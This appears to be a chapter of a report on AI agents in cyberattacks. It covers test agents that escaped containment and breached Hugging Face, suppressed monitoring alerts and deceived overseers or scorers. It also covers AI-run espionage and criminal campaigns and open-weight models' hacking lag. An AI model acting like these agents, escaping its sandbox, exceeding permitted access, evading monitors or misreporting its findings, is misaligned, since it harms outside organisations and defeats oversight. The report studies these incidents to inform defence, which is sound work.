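The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one of its 35 runs, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's, or 21% of its 43 runs. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent and 21% is not the chance that Mythos 5 misbehaves in a test. An agent can influence later ones even after it has been stopped. This also happened at OpenAI, where agents running on a different research model regained administrator access using material that earlier ones had left.

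AISI reports mixed evidence about what the agents took to be real, and does not know when, or how fully, the main agent understood that it was dealing with actual people. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid, so the incident may not reflect how agents behave in ordinary use. The effect on the maintainer would have been the same even if the agent had thought the project was fictional.

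### Meta's model

On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation during a cybersecurity test. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted this as the third such case in recent weeks. In *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, Moon (2026) reports that Meta attributed the model's internet access to an error by the company's evaluation partner. The model then exploited a vulnerability in an outside service.

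These three cases had different immediate causes. OpenAI's agents broke through the limits on their environment, AISI's had permission to use the internet, and Meta's got access through a contractor's mistake. A tester who fixed only one of these problems would still be exposed to the other two.

### What the incidents add to the evidence of ability

The tests on simulated networks did not show whether an agent could complete an attack while someone was defending the target. Hugging Face had a security team and automated detection, and nobody had warned the team to expect a test or relaxed the detection rules. The agents had no copy of the private code that runs the company's systems and no guarantee that a way in existed. They still gained administrative access in less than a day. This is stronger evidence that agents can carry out a complete attack than a perfect score on a simulated network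 without defenders.

The attack is weaker evidence of how well AI agents can avoid detection. Hugging Face caught the agents about two days after they first ran commands on its servers. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. A faster response might have stopped the agents at the first few servers. But most of the agents' efforts at concealment were meant to deceive an automated scorer, and a criminal's agents would have more reason to hide from the victim.

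Several features of the case make it a poor guide to what an ordinary gang could do:

- Hundreds of agents shared discoveries and sacrificed their own chances of passing the test to help the rest. Wijk and colleagues doubt that even a long-lived agent of similar skill could have done as much alone.
- OpenAI gave some of the agents far more computing than its products allow, and paid for all of it.
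- The main model was not available to anyone outside the company.
- Hugging Face has to process files that strangers upload, which leaves it more exposed than most businesses.

Some of these differences will shrink. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and agents run by criminals could also share discoveries. Larkfield Dental does not process strangers' datasets, but it has no AI system to sort its security alerts and nobody in the clinics on Sunday to read them.

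The exposed credentials do not make the attack less realistic, because people leave passwords where others can find them, and human intruders use them too. One accident is not enough to estimate a success rate. OpenAI's agents made many attempts that failed, and if they had failed at Hugging Face as well, far fewer people would have heard of the attempts.

The AISI incident is weaker evidence of hacking skill, since the most serious attempts failed. It also shows that agents will try to deceive people when a technical route is blocked. Deception is a common way into real companies, and a range with no users cannot test for it.

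### The case against testing

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Unlike the university in the ARTEMIS trial, Hugging Face had not agreed to the test, and it had to find out for itself that it was part of an experiment.

The known harm was fairly small. Investigators found limited data loss at Hugging Face, and the agents used a handful of exposed accounts on other services. But the agents had enough access to do much worse. Developers download models and datasets from Hugging Face, so an intruder who altered them could have spread the damage to other companies. The harm stayed small partly because the agents were only pursuing a test score, and testers cannot rely on the next group of agents pursuing an equally harmless goal.

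Containment is also difficult because it has to withstand the ability that the test is meant to measure. OpenAI had described the test environment as "highly isolated", but its agents got out by finding flaws that nobody knew about. The ability to find such flaws is one reason to test these models. Testers don't know in advance how good a model is, which is partly why they need the test, so they have to design the containment for a model that is better than they expect.

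OpenAI never planned to let the public use the model that led the attack. This weakens the usual reply to the containment objection, which is that the model would be more dangerous if people used it untested. The immediate alternatives to testing it were to leave it untested inside the company or not to build it.

Leaving it untested would not have been safe either. The message board and the unauthorized internet access began in ordinary training, where one of the first tasks involved filling in a spreadsheet. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research run used exposed Hugging Face accounts to create a repository there. If a developer had cancelled its hacking tests and changed nothing else, its agents would still have gotten onto the internet. The objection therefore applies to building and training such models at least as much as to testing them, and the problem became obvious during the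 tests.

### Why testers switch safeguards off

OpenAI and AISI both removed safeguards on purpose, because a model that refuses to hack gets a low score regardless of its ability, as GPT-5.5 did on ExploitGym with its safeguards on. Such a score can't be used to judge what a criminal could do after bypassing the safeguards, or with an open-weight model of the same ability.

This justifies turning off refusals and filters but not oversight, because a monitor that stops an agent when it leaves the permitted area doesn't reduce the agent's ability to solve the task. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI found that the monitoring system in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

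That finding is probably right, but OpenAI had expanded and improved its monitoring after the incident, with the incident in mind, so the July version might have done worse. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did on 27 June.

Instructions are another safeguard that testers could leave on. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. Reminding a model to stay within bounds should reduce its measured ability only slightly, provided that it can solve the task within them. But a reminder would not be enough by itself. If a hundredfold drop applied directly to the attack, about seven of the 700 agents would still have taken part, and a single agent found the credentials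 that the others used. The ExploitGym instructions also already specified which flaw to use, and the agents spent days looking for ways around that rule.

### What OpenAI and AISI changed

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs and removed the test from use. By 23 July it had shut down the known work involving the research model's family, and two days later it halted all training and use of the model and models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. These pauses delayed products and research, so they are better evidence that OpenAI took the incident seriously than a statement of regret would be.

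OpenAI now requires staff to monitor a model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. If responders receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The default was the opposite on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody thought stopping it was necessary. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or report that a task is broken, instead of looking for riskier and riskier ways to finish it.

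Adding barriers that do not depend on one another makes containment stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that a test has three barriers and each has a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, all three fail in one test out of 1,000. If a single flaw can defeat all of them, they all fail in one test out of 10. Agents that share what they learn make the second case more likely, since a weakness one agent finds soon becomes available to all of them.

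AISI drew similar lessons. It now requires testers to justify internet access, and it is building finer controls over what agents can reach and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It is also checking that tasks can be solved by the intended route, and auditing past tests for behaviour it may have missed. It still tests models without the developers' filters, and OpenAI's safeguards were off when its models solved Zero Energy later in the year.

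These are sensible changes, but outsiders have little evidence of how well they work. OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded the company's safeguards and its planned remedies. AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review of its own incident and was still settling the scope.

The claim that testing prevents more harm than it causes is still defensible if tests have better monitoring, solvable tasks and a rule to stop when in doubt. It did not hold for every test in July 2026. An organisation that cannot monitor its agents in real time has weak grounds for claiming that running them reduces risk.

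### The California lawsuit

In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. In the suit, he also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", a legal term for something that endangers the community at large. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue.

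OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. The incidents at AISI and Meta support the first part of that reply, but they don't resolve the complaint about how OpenAI handled its own warnings.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". By 7 July, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission and take over an internal service, so a further escape was foreseeable. It is harder to argue that anyone should have predicted that 700 agents would attack one particular company. The suit also cites an October disclosure that agents OpenAI used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That is a serious weakness if monitoring is the main reply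 to the containment objection.

Much of the case against OpenAI rests on what OpenAI itself published. If a court penalizes escapes, developers could become more careful, but they could also disclose less in their incident reports. The outcome will be more useful to other testers if the court penalizes developers for ignoring an alarm rather than for reporting one.

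## Reports of deliberate attacks run by AI

Since November 2025, AI developers and security companies have published a series of cases in which spies and criminals, who unlike OpenAI, AISI and Meta meant to attack someone, gave much of the work to AI agents. These cases show how attackers use the models they can get against victims who want to keep them out. They are harder to check than a laboratory test, because investigators choose what to publish and seldom see the whole attack.

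### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations in several countries. It named the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China does not support hacking. Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, says the group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirms "a handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means three to five, the group got into 10% to 17% of its targets.

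People chose the targets. Claude then examined each organisation's systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It stopped for human approval before using an exploit, before using stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and before the group decided what data to take. According to Anthropic's shorter summary, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

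Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the pace and volume of requests and the pattern of activity. Two examples in the full report show how the work was divided. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a way in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude worked through a database for two to six hours, and the operator worked for five to 20 minutes. In these examples, the operator was therefore busy for between 1 and 14 percent of the time.

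However, a few minutes of human review can greatly improve an attack's chance of success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has five stages and an agent passes each one 70% of the time. Without help, it completes about 17% of its attacks. If a person checks every stage, notices each failure and has the agent try once more, the chance of passing a stage rises to 91%, and the agent completes about 62%. This effect may help explain how GTG-1002 got into real companies when Claude Opus 4.5, a model released two months later, never finished AISI's undefended range The Last Ones. The group could also abandon a difficult target and move on to another, which an agent on a range cannot do.

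Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. ARTEMIS made the same kind of mistake on the university network a few months later. Anthropic called Claude's errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks because the operators had to check every result.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) adds that Claude adapted when it met unexpected systems, and that it collected and compressed tens of thousands of the victim's records. People picked the victims, approved each escalation and directed the final transfer of data to the attackers' own machine, while Claude decided most of what happened in between.

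### The dispute over Anthropic's report

Many security specialists did not believe Anthropic's account, or thought it was exaggerated. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some called it "made up". heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card calling it a "marketing stunt".

The most specific complaint was that the report gave outsiders nothing to check. According to CyberScoop, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces an attacker leaves behind, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, which other organisations can search for in their own systems. One consultant quoted by The Stack summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value".

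This complaint is justified, because without indicators a company that GTG-1002 had attacked could learn of it only from Anthropic, and no rival security firm could confirm that the campaign took place. But the lack of indicators is weak evidence that Anthropic invented anything. Anthropic says it notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, which would have been a reckless claim to make about an invented attack.

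Anthropic also made a mistake that helped the sceptics. Its summary first said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total at the peak of the attack, often several per second. That is still too fast for a person typing, but the error was in the figure meant to show that no human team could have kept up. Speed is also imperfect evidence of autonomy, since an ordinary script can send requests just as quickly without making any decisions.

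Beaumont also objected that existing tools could already do everything the report described. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, similarly doubted that the attackers had got AI models to do things nobody else can get them to do. Anthropic concedes much of this, writing in its report that the group relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools and developed little that was new. The two sides were partly answering different questions. A company that can already detect those tools is equally protected whoever runs them, but attackers who have an AI model run them need fewer skilled people and can go after more victims at once.

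Anthropic's later publications answer some of the criticism. The June study describes the campaign in more technical detail, and a September 2026 report on other cases includes indicators of compromise. Outsiders still cannot confirm the 80 to 90 percent figure, because only Anthropic has the records it used to make the estimate.

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still stated that fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks "have not been reported", in a passage quoted by TechInformed. The campaign did not contradict this, because people had approved every escalation. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told TechInformed that the absence of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers were already using AI to find vulnerabilities and write exploits. In April, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell,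 2026) reported that Google's analysts had not yet widely observed fully agentic attacks on a mass scale.

### An agent that chose its own targets

On 30 July 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-intelligence team, published a case in which the AI made far more of the decisions. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) recounts it for the Texas public institutions the centre helps protect. A Chinese-speaking hacker, acting opportunistically rather than for a state programme, sent an AI agent a single instruction through a messaging app and left it to work.

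The agent started with one kind of software, then concluded that few copies were exposed to the internet and that probably none could be exploited. Without being told to, it looked for a more widespread product. It compared ten product families by how many organisations used them and how serious their known flaws were, then chose a new target. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the operators had chosen the targets themselves.

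The agent attempted more than 460 targets and broke into none. The hacker had three confirmed victims, all attacked by hand. The agent's attacks on its two main choices of software failed for much the same reason: the copies it found required a login.

Unit 42 concluded that autonomous attacks were workable and that "the margin of failure was narrow", because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. To some extent this is true of any failed attack. Still, 460 independent failures would suggest a true success rate below about 0.7%, and these failures are weaker evidence than that because similar settings protected many of the targets. A flaw that could be used without a login might have turned many of the failures into break-ins at once.

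The hacker had set up coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI but used neither for the attacks. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it eventually disabled an account linked to the hacker. Unit 42 thinks these controls probably led the hacker to choose a more permissive model. The case supports the argument that safeguards on closed models give defenders some time to prepare, though GTG-1002 had managed to use Claude despite them.

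Investigators know so much about this campaign because the agent mistakenly exposed its own working files to the internet, including a full log of its reasoning and commands. The log shows that the agent chose new targets after its only instruction, so investigators don't have to infer its autonomy from the speed of its requests. This is the best-documented case of autonomy among the published attacks, although the autonomous part of the campaign achieved nothing.

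### Spies and extortionists who kept control

More successful attackers have supervised their agents more closely. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, whereas earlier criminals had mainly asked a chatbot for help. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

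One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, spied on governments and makers of military drones, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic believes it is connected to Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations. It took more than 300,000 national identity records and the registry data of over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa.

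AI workflows ran much of this operation, from researching victims to extracting data, and people stepped in mainly to improve the workflows. AI also ran commands inside victims' networks, though Anthropic says it did so under the group's direction. When a security product detected some of the group's malicious software, agents rebuilt the software until the product no longer detected it. That weakens Beaumont's reassurance that existing detections would still work, because a detection that works against the first version of a tool may fail against a replacement built the same day.

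The report also describes criminals suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same criminal then collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In a separate break-in, an attacker who started with one stolen token gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

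These attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, so these attacks don't show what a criminal could do with a model like the ones that solved Zero Energy.

Google reported a similar case in September, in which criminals took over an organisation's cloud computing and used it to run a team of AI agents. The agents completed a mass exploitation campaign in six hours, according to ITPro. Google evidently did not count this as a fully autonomous attack, since its September report found none in the wild (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

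A campaign in late August is harder to classify. Attackers exploited flaws in print-management software made by the Australian company PaperCut, and hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, believes they relied on language models to build their exploits. The intruder went from one foothold to administrative control of the victim's whole network within minutes. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) reports that language models also helped compile the lists of targets. Even so, a person could have taken a minute to decide whom to attack.

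### TrendAI's three servers

In October 2026, TrendAI, the enterprise security division of Trend Micro, published an analysis of three servers that attackers had left exposed. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the findings. All three attackers had targets in Japan, and they used AI to very different extents.

On one server, a platform called CyberStrikeAI divided the work of an attack among 44 agents. Its workflow covered the whole attack, from studying a target to stealing data, and it wrote a report on each organisation in the same format. TrendAI found these reports for at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them Japanese. The uniform reports and indexes of evidence suggest that the platform ran the workflow itself, since a person's notes would have been less regular.

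The attacker behind another server led the work personally and used a language model to speed up planning and tool-building. Over 24 days in August and September, this attacker stole land and business records, Windows passwords and email. The owner of the last server was experienced and had used AI in at least six campaigns since January, but only to help write tools and scripts.

In the CyberStrikeAI case, the agents had tested weaknesses at 19 organisations, but this does not mean they stole data from all 19. The clearest loss of data came from the campaign that a person directed. TrendAI could not tell which AI models the attackers had used, and it found no evidence that the three cases had the same operator.

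TrendAI said that AI had enlarged the attackers' workforce, but that the work still consisted of "looking for unlocked doors". This might be little comfort to Larkfield, whose booking software is out of date, because a human gang had to think the clinics were worth a few hours of its time, while 44 agents can look for a way in whether or not the clinics have anything valuable.

### Google and exploit_agent

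The attack that Google announced in November, and that Otto called fully automated, was discovered through an exposed server. Google's analysts found a system there, which they named exploit_agent. It used several language models to watch for patches to popular web software, work out which flaw each patch fixed, write an exploit and launch it.

The same server held data stolen from victims, from which Google inferred that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held scripts for later stages of an intrusion, including one that removed rival attackers' tools.

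It is not fully clear how much of the attack the AI carried out. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the Google report, told Information Age that the system automated finding the vulnerability, writing the exploit, and using it to gain unauthorized access. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, said it went from a published fix to "an attempted break-in" without a person steering each step. Neither description covers what happened after the attacker got in. The scripts on the server show that the operator was equipped to continue, but not whether an agent or a person ran them.

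The stolen data shows that the attack achieved its final objective. The public evidence that AI did this without human help is weaker than the evidence that it broke in without human help, so it is safer to say that exploit_agent automated the break-in than that it automated the whole attack.

It is also unclear how the victims were chosen. The preference for French media sites seems like a person's decision, but the operator might have picked the sites one by one, given the system a list, or only named a country. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google as saying that attackers had worked "without a human in the loop for the first time". A comment in the system's settings called it a "pilot", which suggests that the operator was still testing it.

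It is also unclear how well the system worked. Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had successfully attacked, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). The published description would fit a system that broke into two small websites or one that broke into 2,000, which would pose very different dangers.

Google did not name a group or state as responsible. The comments in the settings were in Russian, so the operator probably spoke the language, but attackers can copy code from each other, comments included.

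Whatever its success rate, exploit_agent could raise what Rescorla called the public cost of fixing a flaw. In 2004, a person had to work out how to exploit each patched flaw. If a system does this automatically, attackers could use any patch to develop an attack on the people slowest to install it, even if the flaw is too obscure for a human attacker to have bothered with.

For now, these systems are easy to notice because, according to Google, they "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that defenders can recognise. Google expects them to become stealthier as the underlying models improve. Otto reports that Google thinks it "highly likely" that attackers will keep using such systems against organisations around the world.

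Other attackers have automated parts of an intrusion with open-source tools built for penetration testers. Google saw one such tool used in an intrusion at an American aerospace organisation, and another used to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses. The users include criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups, one of which was building its own system. On 13 November, three days before Google's report, the FBI warned that attackers had used a similar tool since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and energy.

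### Why there are several firsts

Anthropic, Google and journalists covering them have each described an attack as the first of its kind. These claims mostly do not conflict, because each depends on qualifications that headlines tend to omit.

Anthropic called its 2025 case the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". The word "largely" allows for the human approvals, and "documented" allows for earlier attacks that nobody reported. Google's claim concerns attackers who automated the discovery and use of a vulnerability with no human involved. Vanderlee made a narrower claim, calling the case "the first example that we identified". The intrusion at Hugging Face came earlier, but it doesn't contradict Google's claim, which was about deliberate attackers.

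Each of these attacks can be called a first only because it involved AI or a language model. In 1988 the Morris worm spread through much of the early internet without anyone steering it. But it followed a fixed program, so it could not have switched to targeting a different kind of software after finding too few copies of the first.

The four questions about autonomy are more useful than the word "first" for comparing the cases.

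| Case | Who chose the targets? | Who directed the steps? | Did people step in? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | People | Mostly Claude | Yes, at perhaps 4–6 decisions per campaign | A handful of about 30 targets |
| Unit 42's case | The agent | The agent | No, in the autonomous phase | None of more than 460; three others by hand |
| GTG-20006 | People | AI workflows, under human direction | Yes, mainly to refine the workflows | Data stolen from several organisations |
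| CyberStrikeAI | Unclear | 44 agents | Unclear | At least 19 organisations tested |
| exploit_agent | Unclear; possibly people | The agents, at least as far as getting in | No, according to Google | Stolen data found; number of victims not disclosed |

People kept some control in the deliberate attacks with the best-documented successes. The agent that most clearly acted on its own failed every time. The intrusion at Hugging Face shows that AI can succeed autonomously, though few criminals could match the resources behind it.

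Part of the explanation is probably that people can catch passwords the AI has invented, as GTG-1002's operators had to, and stop an agent before it sets off an alarm. Skilled attackers also have more to lose. A state espionage group that has spent months getting into a ministry will not want an agent to expose it with a careless command, while an opportunist who targets hundreds of strangers loses little if one attack fails. If so, less careful attackers will tend to be the first to give AI full control, and their results will make autonomous attacks look weaker than they could be.

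### What investigators can see

An AI developer can see what attackers asked its model to do and how the model responded, but not what the attackers did elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used. A security company may find tools, lists and stolen files on an attacker's server without knowing which model was used or who launched the attack. A victim sees what happened on its own network and can only guess at the rest. Hugging Face, for example, could tell that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was.

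An investigator needs more than one of these views to establish that an attack was both autonomous and successful. In Unit 42's case, the attacker's files contained the agent's reasoning, and OpenAI separately confirmed its part of the account. Published accounts of exploit_agent rely mainly on evidence from a single server. A victim's public account of the break-in would add a great deal, but companies seldom want to give one.

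Unit 42, TrendAI and Google all found their most revealing evidence on machines that the attackers, or their agents, had left exposed by mistake. Such evidence underrepresents attackers who protect their servers, who may well be more skilled. Selecting cases for publication creates a bias the other way, towards striking ones. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel. Reports like these can establish that something has happened at least once, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens.

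The companies also have products to sell. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" while promoting a Google product for defending against them. The underlying report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), invites readers to request a demonstration. Anthropic ended its account of GTG-1002 by advising security teams to try AI for defence, and said its own investigators had used Claude extensively.

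Several rival companies have described the same trend, so they are unlikely to have invented it. Their agreement is weaker evidence against exaggeration, because they all benefit when customers worry about AI attacks.

A security company's statements deserve more trust when they work against its sales pitch. Palo Alto Networks reported that the agent it caught had not broken into anything. TrendAI said that attackers were still looking for systems left unsecured. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, told Newsweek that attackers mostly "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only much faster and on a larger scale. All three imply that an organization can largely protect itself by installing patches and requiring logins, without buying anything from these companies.

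Anthropic's incentives for reporting attacks are more mixed than a security company's. A report that criminals used Claude advertises how capable Claude is, but it also shows regulators and customers that Anthropic's safeguards failed. Disclosure is therefore partly against the company's interest. It could have banned the accounts and said nothing, and the public would then know much less about these attacks.

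### A wider sample of 832 accounts

To put the dramatic cases in context, Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched what each one did to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample probably underrepresents people who asked a question or two and gave up.

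Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. Sixty-nine percent used it to develop the means for an attack, nearly always by writing malicious software, and about 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 of the 832 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. That share would be far higher if GTG-1002 were typical.

In the gang's attack on Larkfield, this would be the difference between asking an AI model to write a program the evening before and having it search for the patient files after the break-in. The program might do just as much damage, but a person would still have to make the decisions inside the network. The study found many more attackers using the AI in the first way.

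Attackers' use of AI changed modestly between the first and second halves of the year. Tool development fell by 12% and phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages) by 8.6%, while searches for accounts inside a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%. These changes suggest that attackers are using AI more after they break in.

Anthropic reported that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the threat the person posed, how far the model could help, and the actual or possible harm. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the increase. Anthropic's safeguards and investigators also supplied part of each score, and Claude graded the attackers' technical skill. The increase is too large to dismiss, but without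 an outside assessment of the same accounts, it is hard to tell how much of it reflects a change in the attackers.

Accounts that used Claude to move through a victim's network scored 10.5 points higher, on average, than those that did not. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, which gives more weight to the most harmful kinds of work. Attackers' technical sophistication was only weakly related to the rest of the score (a correlation of 0.28), so it would have been a poor predictor of how much danger came from their use of AI.

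Counting the techniques each attacker used did not identify the most dangerous attackers either. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because its AI joined the stages of the attack together and decided what to try next. ATT&CK has no entry for this, so an analyst using it can record that the intruder moved from one machine to another, but not whether a person or an AI model decided to do it.

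## How soon attackers gain the same abilities

No published account of a deliberate attack shows criminals using a model as strong as the ones that solved Zero Energy. Defenders keep their head start until attackers can get a comparable model that nobody controls. Each time a software maker publishes a patch, a shorter race begins, with attackers trying to exploit the flaw before defenders install the fix.

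### Matching open models to older closed ones

AISI measures the head start by comparing release dates. It gives an open-weight model the tests it has already given to closed models, finds the closed model with the most similar results, and counts the months between the two releases. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On AISI's narrow hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, so GLM-5.2 was four months behind.

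In July, AISI put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the leading closed models. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. The midpoint of the range fell from 8 months to 5.5, so defenders lost nearly a third of their time to prepare. The matches between open and closed models on narrow tasks stayed the same when AISI raised its token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, so they don't depend on the low limit that makes newer models look weaker.

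Both open models were further behind on cyber ranges than on narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on narrow tasks, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking. This puts V4-Pro more than seven months behind at running a long attack, which is outside AISI's headline estimate.

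AISI gives the range results less weight because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It also cannot tell whether the open models stalled because a step required too much hacking skill or because they could not follow a long plan. If planning was the problem, general improvements in handling long tasks could close the gap without any new hacking skill.

The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when the leading models improve faster. If the length of task the leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks 36% to 55% as long. If the doubling time fell to three months, a model with the same lag could complete tasks only 20% to 40% as long.

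The method also measures only how long open models took in the past to reach a level that closed models had already passed. AISI warned that its July result was "not predictive" of whether open models would repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in the spring of 2026.

### Kimi K3

The first sign came within weeks, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together before Moonshot published the weights. The table gives the results CAISI (2026) reported.

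| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench (of 41) | | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.6 never did, although the two models got about equally far on average. One success in 10 is consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%, so it is a poor basis for ranking Kimi K3 against other models. It does show that an open-weight model could take over a small, weakly defended network without help once it had a way in. Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits, and on ExploitBench it never ran its own code on the target.

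The American models ran without the safeguards of their public versions, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The table therefore overstates how far Kimi K3 trails the American models for a criminal, who could use all of its abilities. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

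### Catching up with the spring models

In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would withhold its weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger a known flaw. The leading closed models had done as well in June.

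GLM-5.3 was further behind at turning flaws into working attacks. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Z.ai's own figures, reported by the journalists Baptista and Chen. Z.ai also timed both models on a set of attack-building tasks. Mythos 5 finished 181 within two hours and 247 within six, while GLM-5.3 finished 105 and 130. Mythos 5 completed more than twice as many additional tasks as GLM-5.3 in the last four hours, so a short test would have understated the gap between them.

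Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), that the model had strong abilities to build complete exploits, like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks to estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. This result can't be compared with GPT-6 Astra's 59% average success rate on Irregular's scenarios, because completing a scenario once is easier than completing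 it reliably.

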